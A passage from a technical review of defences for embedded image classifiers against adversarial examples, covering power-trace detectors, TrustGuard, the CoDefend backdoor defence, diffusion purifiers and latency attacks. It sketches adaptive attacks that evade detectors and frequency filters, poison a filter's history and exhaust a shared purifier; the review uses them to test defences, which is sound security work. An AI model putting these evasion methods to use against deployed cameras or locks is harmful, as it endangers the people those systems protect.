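But this attacker changes only the strength of the perturbation. The attacker still computes its direction from the classifier alone, without trying to produce a normal power trace. Each step also cuts the strength by a factor of two or five, so the search could skip a narrow range of strengths that would fool both the network and the detector. The 500 runs apparently repeated the attack on one representative image from each data set, so they are less varied than attacks on 500 different images.

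A stronger attack would include the detector in its objective. The last layer uses the same weights for every image, so any effect of the image on its power use has to come from the values that enter the layer. Let $h(x)$ be those values, $t$ the class the attacker wants and $x_t$ a real image of that class. The attacker could then look for a small perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta,\, t) + \lambda\,\lVert h(x+\delta) - h(x_t)\rVert^2$$

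The first term pushes the network towards the wrong class, and the second makes the last layer do nearly the same arithmetic as it does for a real image of that class. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the match is close enough, the power traces should match too, and the attacker never has to measure the device. Monitoring only the last layer makes this easier, because the attacker can ignore the other layers.

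The opponent Paul and Zuzak describe, who may know all the weights, could attempt this attack. It might still fail if a close match requires a visible change to the image. Ding and colleagues argue that deliberately controlling the electromagnetic signals would be extremely hard, but they didn't test it either. Moitra and Panda note that attacks targeting the classifier and the detector together had weakened earlier detectors built from neural networks.

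### Heat, ageing and recalibration

A chip's power use also changes with temperature and age. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that the detector can't distinguish an attack from a hardware fault, an altered network or slow drift. They propose repeating the calibration periodically to correct for drift, but they didn't test either board at different temperatures or over time.

Small drifts in the average similarity could cause many false alarms. With the limit at 4.66 standard deviations and a normal distribution, a shift of one standard deviation would cause about 11 false alarms a day at one image per second, and a shift of two would cause about 340. An outdoor camera might need separate templates for cold nights and hot afternoons.

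Recalibration needs clean inputs whose classes are known. At 101 images per class, CIFAR-10 requires 1,010 images, or about 3.1 MB uncompressed, which is three times the flash memory of a typical microcontroller. The device could download them in batches over a secure link. Calibrating on live camera images would be risky, because an attacker could show the camera altered images during calibration and cause the detector to treat them as normal. Templates also depend on the individual hardware, so a manufacturer would have to calibrate each unit separately.

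### After an alarm

An alarm doesn't reveal the correct class, so the device needs a rule for what to do next. Paul and Zuzak describe two ways to connect the detector. In the gated mode, the device withholds its answer until the check is complete. In the passive mode, it answers at once and any alarm follows. A door lock should use the gated mode, because the door might already be open when an alarm arrives after an 871-millisecond delay. The passive mode suits a people counter, which can correct its total afterwards.

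A lock can respond to an alarm by staying shut and taking another picture. This delays an honest visitor by about a second and removes most random false alarms. If someone is wearing an adversarial pattern, it will be in the next picture too, but the repeated alarms would keep the door closed. The lock could then ask for a code. Other devices that have a connection could send the picture to a larger neural network elsewhere.

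Refusing to answer isn't always safe, though. A vehicle's pedestrian-detection camera can't ignore an image because processing it produced an unusual power trace, and stopping the vehicle at every alarm would let an attacker halt it at will. After an alarm, the vehicle should probably rely more on its other sensors.

Waiting for two alarms in a row would sharply reduce false alarms if those alarms were independent. At the upper bound of 0.047% for the false-alarm rate, a camera that takes one image a second would have two false alarms in a row only about once every 50 days. But the rule would miss an attack that lasts for a single image, and it wouldn't help with drift, which causes many alarms close together. A long run of alarms across changing scenes is more likely to mean that the device needs recalibration or repair.

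## Running the defence on a gateway or server

A device that raises an alarm can send the picture to a gateway or server for a closer check. These computers can run defences that would take a microcontroller minutes or hours, but every device then depends on one machine and one connection.

### TrustGuard's three tiers

*TrustGuard* (Mohamed, Maatouk and colleagues, 2026) divides a defence for road cameras and traffic sensors among three computers. A Raspberry Pi 4 next to the sensor checks for suspicious inputs. A nearby mini PC with 16 GB of memory compares readings from several sensors, and a server with RTX 3090 graphics cards retrains the models on new attacks and sends out updates. An earlier, unrelated malware detector that reads power traces is also called TrustGuard.

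The detector on the Raspberry Pi applies a Fourier transform, which describes a picture by how quickly its brightness changes across the image. It sorts the result into low, middle and high frequencies and compares each band with earlier pictures:

$$s_k = \frac{|C_k - \mu_k|}{\sigma_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}}, \qquad s = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here $C_k$ is the strength of band $k$ in the new picture, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its usual mean and standard deviation. The weight $w_k$ depends on $\alpha_k$, the band's accuracy in detecting recent attacks. With invented values, the calculation looks like this:

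| Band | Usual mean | Standard deviation | New picture | $s_k$ | $\alpha_k$ | $w_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 5 | 52 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Middle | 20 | 4 | 26 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| High | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.41 |

The total is about 2.2. If it exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm and removes the unusual frequencies. Otherwise, it passes the picture on unchanged and adds it to the history. The weights adapt only a little because accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so even a band that never detected an attack would keep a weight of at least about 16%.

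The published threshold doesn't fit these formulas. If a band's strength follows a normal distribution, both $s_k$ and the weighted total average 0.80 on clean pictures, whatever the weights. Mohamed and colleagues found that thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8 worked well. With equal weights and independent bands, a threshold of 0.8 would flag almost half of all clean pictures, and 0.5 would flag about four in five. They report false alarms on only 3.7%, so their program presumably rescales the scores in a step the paper leaves out.

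They tested the system on public collections of traffic signs, traffic video and driving video, with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.1:

| Attack | Detection accuracy | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.3% | 4.1% |
| PGD | 93.8% | 8.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.2% | 12.5% |
| Attack on data over time | 92.7% | 10.2% |
| Simulated physical attack | 88.9% | 16.7% |

These figures cover detection only. Mohamed and colleagues don't report how often the model classifies a picture correctly after the filter has cleaned it, so robust accuracy is unknown. Detection accuracy also fell from 95.3% to 87.5% as the perturbations grew, although larger perturbations should produce more unusual frequencies and be easier to detect.

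The abstract credits the filter on the device with the average accuracy of 92.6% and a processing time of 23 milliseconds. Tests with parts of the system switched off give a different picture:

| Configuration | Detection accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.6% | 23 ms |
| Without the mini PC | 88.9% | 19 ms |
| Without the server | 87.2% | 21 ms |
| Without the frequency filter | 84.3% | 37 ms |
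| Device only | 79.8% | 18 ms |

The device reaches 79.8% on its own. The full system takes 23 milliseconds, only 5 more than the device alone, yet the mini PC needs 18 milliseconds for processing, before any network delay. Either the 23 milliseconds cover only the device's share of the work, or at most about a quarter of the pictures reach the mini PC.

The energy figure is also hard to believe. Using 2.1 joules in 23 milliseconds requires 91 watts, about six times what a Raspberry Pi 4's 15-watt power supply can deliver, so the figure may include the other computers. The detector needs 142 MB of memory, over a thousand times what a typical microcontroller has, so TrustGuard's "device" has the resources of a small gateway.

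The comparison with five rivals also adds little. Mohamed and colleagues describe one rival as a survey of residual networks and another as a study of network intrusion detection, and neither is a defence against adversarial examples.

They didn't test an attack designed to avoid the filter. Such an attack could raise the model's loss while keeping every band close to its usual strength:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\; J(x+\delta,\, y) - \lambda \sum_k \left(\frac{C_k(x+\delta)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

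PGD can solve this approximately because the Fourier transform has an exact gradient. An attacker could also shift the history, since the program learns from every picture it accepts. If it kept the last 1,000 pictures, a 30-frame-a-second camera would replace the whole history in 33 seconds. Pictures that stay just below the threshold could gradually move the means until a strong perturbation looks normal.

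The mini PC's check on neighbouring sensors is more promising. It compares their readings with one another and with physical limits, such as a car's maximum acceleration. If one camera reports an empty road while the detectors on either side count 40 vehicles a minute, something is wrong, even if the picture's frequencies look normal. An attacker would have to fool several sensors in consistent ways. A single device can't make this check, which is a good reason to involve a gateway.

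### CoDefend

An earlier design, CoDefend, divides the work similarly but defends against backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor during training, and the model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a sticky note on a stop sign. CoDefend checks the model on the device and repairs it on a nearby server (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *A collaborative deep learning microservice for backdoor defenses in Industrial IoT networks*).

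The device blends each test picture with 100 clean pictures and runs the model on all the blends. If there is no trigger, the mixed content confuses the model and its answers vary. A trigger usually survives the blending and produces the same confident answer each time. Shannon entropy measures the difference:

$$H = -\sum_j y_j \log_2 y_j$$

where $y_j$ is the probability of class $j$. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.85 bits, and probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give 0.14. The device averages the entropy over the 100 blends and flags the picture if the result is too low.

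The server then trains a generative model to add the trigger to clean pictures. It retrains the backdoored model on these pictures with their correct labels. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 98–100% to 0–3% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1–3 percentage points.

Checking Liu and colleagues' test set of 1,000 pictures would take 100,000 runs of the model. At the speeds Huckelberry and colleagues measured, this would take about an hour on the fastest microcontroller and almost seven hours on the slowest. That may be acceptable for a check before installation, but half of the test pictures already contained the trigger. A buyer checking a new model before anyone has used the trigger would have no such pictures and would find nothing.

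Once CoDefend has repaired the model, the device no longer needs the server. Purification, by contrast, has to process every suspicious picture.

### Hiding the perturbation in noise

A diffusion model is a network that generates pictures by removing noise in steps. A purifier adds random noise to an existing picture to swamp the perturbation, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to the classifier. The model was trained on clean pictures, so it tends to restore ordinary detail and leave out the attacker's changes.

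How much noise this takes depends on the size of the perturbation $\delta$. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy versions of a clean picture and of its altered copy is

$$D_{KL} = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A change of 8 grey levels to every value of a 32×32 colour picture has an L2 norm of 1.74 on a 0–1 scale, which gives:

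| Noise, in grey levels | $\sigma$ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.25 | 24.2 |
| 128 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 255 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 510 | 2 | 0.4 |

Noise strong enough to almost hide the perturbation also hides most of the picture, so purifiers usually add less noise and rely on the diffusion model to remove what remains of the perturbation.

To remove the noise, the network $D$ estimates the clean picture, and the program moves part of the way towards that estimate:

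$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\sigma_{\text{new}} - \sigma)\,\frac{x - D(x,\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

When the noise level falls from 1.0 to 0.8, a pixel with a value of 0.90 and an estimate of 0.50 moves to 0.82. The program repeats this until almost no noise is left.

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) starts with far more noise than earlier purifiers. To keep the picture recognisable, it pulls each early step back towards a slightly randomised copy of the input. When the noise starts at level 16, the pull stops at about level 0.6, and the diffusion model completes the remaining steps without it.

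This pull is risky because the input may be the attacker's picture. The best results came with random changes of length 0.4 to 1.0, shorter than the perturbation's maximum length of 1.74. A random direction among 3,072 values is also almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the perturbation, so the target still contains nearly all of it. Most of the protection must therefore come from the steps after the pull stops. The paper's own test supports this, because robust accuracy fell almost to zero when the pull continued to the end.

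### How well purifiers resist adaptive attacks

A purifier adds new random noise on each run, so a fair test uses PGD+EOT, which combines PGD with the gradient averaging described in the section on fixed filters. Nguyen and colleagues list these results for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels:

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, a purifier from 2022 | 90.07% | 63.06% | 46.84% |
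| Lee and Kim's purifier, 2023 | 90.16% | 70.47% | 55.82% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 71.09% | 59.52% |
| Adversarial training, 2021 | 87.51% | 63.38% | 66.01% |

NADD is more accurate than the adversarially trained network under AutoAttack but less accurate under PGD+EOT. Each figure is only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, so the fair comparison uses the lower figure for each defence, which is 59.52% for NADD and 63.38% for adversarial training. Adversarial training also adds no delay. Purifiers probably do better under AutoAttack because their randomness disrupts the attack. Older purifiers did much worse under adaptive attack. PixelDefend, for example, kept only 9% accuracy under BPDA.

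On ImageNet, NADD reached 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4 levels. Nguyen and colleagues call this a record, 2.07 points ahead of Lee and Kim's 42.15%. But two other papers on purification list the 42.15% as a PGD+EOT result, so the two figures may come from different attacks. The test also used only 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, more than the claimed lead.

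The record also does not extend to all adversarially trained networks. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, list one with a large modern architecture that reaches 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.96% on clean pictures. Both figures are higher than NADD's, but the comparison is unequal because the architectures differ.

Huang and colleagues' own purifier works on a compressed version of the picture and removes the noise in very few steps, guided by a map of the picture's edges. They trained it on adversarial examples for a particular classifier. On ImageNet, it scored 78.0% on clean pictures and 74.8% under AutoAttack.

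A loss of three points under attack is surprisingly small. Huang and colleagues list PGD+EOT results for competing methods but not for DBLP, and they don't make clear whether the attacker computed gradients through the purifier. An attack that itself uses a diffusion model reduced accuracy to 63.0% in ten steps, while 200 steps of ordinary PGD with the same budget left it at 74.2%. An attack designed for DBLP might reduce accuracy much further.

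One clear advantage of purification is that it depends less on the type of perturbation. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained network kept 70.72% accuracy under L∞ attacks but only 28.98% under L2 attacks. Purification with DBLP scored 58.4% and 59.4%.

### A blur before the diffusion model

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) blur the picture before they purify it. For ImageNet, their filter replaces each pixel with the mean of its 14 neighbours in a 3×5 block. A diffusion model built to sharpen low-resolution pictures then restores the detail.

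The blur closely resembles PDAAA's smoothing, but Dai and colleagues smooth every pixel and need no search. These are their results under AutoAttack on ImageNet, with a budget of 8 levels:

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Blur only | 55.85% |
| Sharpening only | 41.23% |
| Both | 67.61% |

The blur takes about 3 milliseconds on the graphics cards used. A microcontroller could run it too, since blurring a 96×96 colour picture takes only about 390,000 additions.

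The weakness is in the attack. Dai and colleagues wrote the blur so that the software passes no gradient back through it, and their adaptive attacks used gradients from the diffusion model alone. They present this as added protection, but it is gradient masking of the simplest kind. A mean filter is linear, so an attacker can write it as a matrix $K$ and compute the exact gradient:

$$\nabla_x J\bigl(f(Kx), y\bigr) = K^{T}\,\nabla_z J\bigl(f(z), y\bigr)\Big|_{z=Kx}$$

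Here $f$ stands for everything after the blur. Random changes of 8 levels to the 14 neighbours typically average out to about 2, but an attacker who uses this gradient can change them all in the same direction. The average then changes by the full 8 levels, as with PDAAA's averaging. Dai and colleagues write that adaptive attacks can neutralise a Gaussian blur. Their Gaussian blur is also linear, so the same attack should work on it.

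Their adversarial examples were also fragile. Rounding them to whole grey levels and repeating the classifier's usual preprocessing was enough alone to raise accuracy to 38%. Rounding shouldn't erase changes of up to 8 levels, so many of these examples probably lay just across the boundary between two classes.

Pictures that an attacker generates from scratch are harder to purify because they contain no separate perturbation to remove. Against one such attack on ImageNet, the combined method kept 42% accuracy, compared with about 25% for four older purifiers. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also recommend using the purified pictures mainly to detect attacks, because their quality can be low.

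### The delay budget

A picture of $B$ bytes has to cross a link of $R$ bits a second before purification can start:

$$T = \frac{8B}{R} + T_{\text{purify}}$$

A 96×96 colour picture has 27,648 bytes and takes 0.22 seconds at 1 Mbit/s. With DBLP's 0.2 seconds, the total is 0.42 seconds, before classification and the reply. A camera at 30 frames a second takes a new picture every 0.033 seconds. The purifiers compare as follows:

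| Purifier | Hardware | Purification | Total at 1 Mbit/s | Total at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | Not named | 0.2 s | 0.42 s | 0.22 s |
| Blur and 4 sharpening steps | RTX 3090 | 0.4 s | 0.62 s | 0.42 s |
| Blur and 15 sharpening steps | RTX 3090 | 1.1 s | 1.32 s | 1.12 s |
| NADD | H100 | 1.08 s | 1.30 s | 1.10 s |

These times are for ImageNet pictures. NADD and the blur method used 256×256 pictures, which have about seven times as many pixels as the camera's, so purifying the camera's pictures may take less time. Dai and colleagues needed 0.07 seconds for 32×32 pictures.

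Times from different papers are hard to compare. For DiffPure on ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds, Dai and colleagues 13.3 and Huang and colleagues about 53. Differences in hardware and settings probably explain the spread. DBLP's 0.2 seconds is a poor guide to how much computing a real service would need, because the graphics card isn't named. NADD's claimed speed-up of 47 times is slightly too high, since its own timings of 46.98 and 1.08 seconds give 43.5. The slower method in that comparison also runs its diffusion model eight times.

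Whether a delay of 0.42 seconds is too long depends on the task. It is acceptable for a door lock, but a car at 50 km/h travels almost six metres in that time. A faster link helps little once purification accounts for most of the delay.

The service also has to keep up with the rate at which pictures arrive. At 0.2 seconds per picture, one purifier handles five a second if it processes them one at a time. A single camera at 30 frames a second would need six purifiers and a link of 6.6 Mbit/s. A thousand cameras that each send one picture a second would need 200 purifiers at DBLP's speed, or 1,080 H100 cards at NADD's. Few operators would pay for that to protect cheap cameras, so a practical service has to let most pictures bypass the purifier.

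### Purifying only the suspicious pictures

A gate on the device or gateway can decide which pictures need purification. If the gate costs $C_g$ per picture, the heavy defence costs $C_h$ and the gate escalates a share $q$ of pictures, the expected cost is

$$E[C] = C_g + qC_h, \qquad q = pd + (1-p)a$$

Here $p$ is the share of attacked pictures, $d$ is the gate's detection rate and $a$ is its false-alarm rate. TrustGuard averages about 89.6% for $d$ and 3.7% for $a$. If one picture in a thousand is an attack, $q$ is 3.8%, and almost all of it comes from false alarms. If the gate takes 23 milliseconds and the heavy stage takes 0.42 seconds, the average time per picture is about 39 milliseconds. A gate with fewer false alarms, which AdvScan might be, would reduce the heavy stage's share of that average time.

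Escalated pictures still take about 0.44 seconds, which is longer than the average. The gate also limits accuracy, because the attacks it misses go straight to the unprotected model. If it catches 89.6% of attacks and 74.8% of those are labelled correctly after purification, only about 67% of attacked pictures get the right label by this route.

### Attacks that slow the service down

An attacker can cause harm without fooling the classifier, by making the model do so much work that its answer comes late or the device's battery runs down. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks. They can leave the model's answer correct, in which case a monitor that checks only accuracy would miss them. They also need far fewer requests than an ordinary flood of network traffic, because one normal-looking picture can trigger a lot of computation.

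Object detectors are a common target. They propose many boxes around possible objects and then compare overlapping boxes to remove duplicates. In the worst case, 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 boxes need about 50 million. An attacker can therefore slow a detector by making it propose thousands of false boxes.

Gu and colleagues describe how attackers can target networks that normally save work on easy inputs, by steering inputs onto the path that takes more computation. A two-stage defence has the same weakness in its filter. TrustGuard's filter should be easy to attack this way, because the attacker needs only a picture with unusual frequencies. A finely patterned shirt or a noisy video signal might be enough. If every picture triggers an alarm, $q$ rises from 3.8% to 100% and the load on the purifier grows 26-fold.

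One camera can block a shared service. Suppose four cameras, each running at 30 frames a second, share a purifier that handles five frames a second. The cameras normally send it about 4.5 frames a second. If an attacker trips the gate on every frame from one camera, they send about 33, and the queue grows by 28 frames a second. After ten seconds, a new frame from any camera waits almost a minute.

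Gu and colleagues suggest a work budget, which limits how much work may enter a computationally heavy stage, as distinct from how many results may leave it. Discarding a purifier's late results would save no computation, because the graphics card has already done the work. In the example above, the operator could limit each camera to 1.25 escalations a second, a quarter of the purifier's capacity, so the other three cameras would keep their share.

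The limit protects the service but may not protect the camera. An attacker could reach the limit with harmless patterned pictures and then show the camera the real adversarial example. The operator has to decide in advance whether to accept suspicious pictures beyond the limit, which lets the attack through, or reject them, which lets the attacker shut the camera down.

Developers can also adapt adversarial training to slow-down attacks. Instead of searching only for perturbations that raise the model's loss, the training program searches for those that create the most work, $W$:

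$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[J(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \max_{\delta\in S} W(\theta,x+\delta)\Bigr]$$

For an object detector, $W$ could be a smooth estimate of the number of boxes, so that the network learns not to propose thousands of false boxes. This training suits a gate much less well, because a gate that learns to ignore small perturbations will miss more adversarial examples as well as escalating fewer of an attacker's decoys. Raising the gate's threshold has the same effect.

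### Privacy, lost connections and shared failures

A purifier needs the unencrypted picture, so encrypting it in transit doesn't hide it from whoever runs the server. Running the purifier on a gateway inside the home or factory avoids sending pictures to an outside company, though a small gateway may lack the graphics card that diffusion needs. Mohamed and colleagues suggest federated learning and other privacy techniques for later versions of TrustGuard. Federated learning would protect pictures used for training but not those sent for purification.

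A two-stage design sends far fewer pictures off the camera, but an attacker who can trigger the gate can also undo this by making the camera upload everything it sees. The work budget also limits this leak, since a camera limited to 1.25 escalations a second can send at most about 4% of its frames.

If the connection fails, the device has to act alone. TrustGuard can fall back on earlier valid inputs or switch to a cautious mode, such as conservative traffic-light timings. If the device used its unprotected model instead, an attacker could jam the link and then show it the adversarial image. An adversarially trained model on the device would be a better fallback, because it needs no connection.

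A shared service can slow down as more devices join, even without an attack. TrustGuard's processing time rose from 21 milliseconds with 10 devices to 65 milliseconds with 1,000, about twice the time between frames at 30 frames a second. The server also sends new models and settings to every device, so one update can protect a whole city from a new attack, but a faulty or malicious update can disable the defence everywhere. An operator can reduce this risk by trying each update on a few devices first and keeping the previous version ready on every device.
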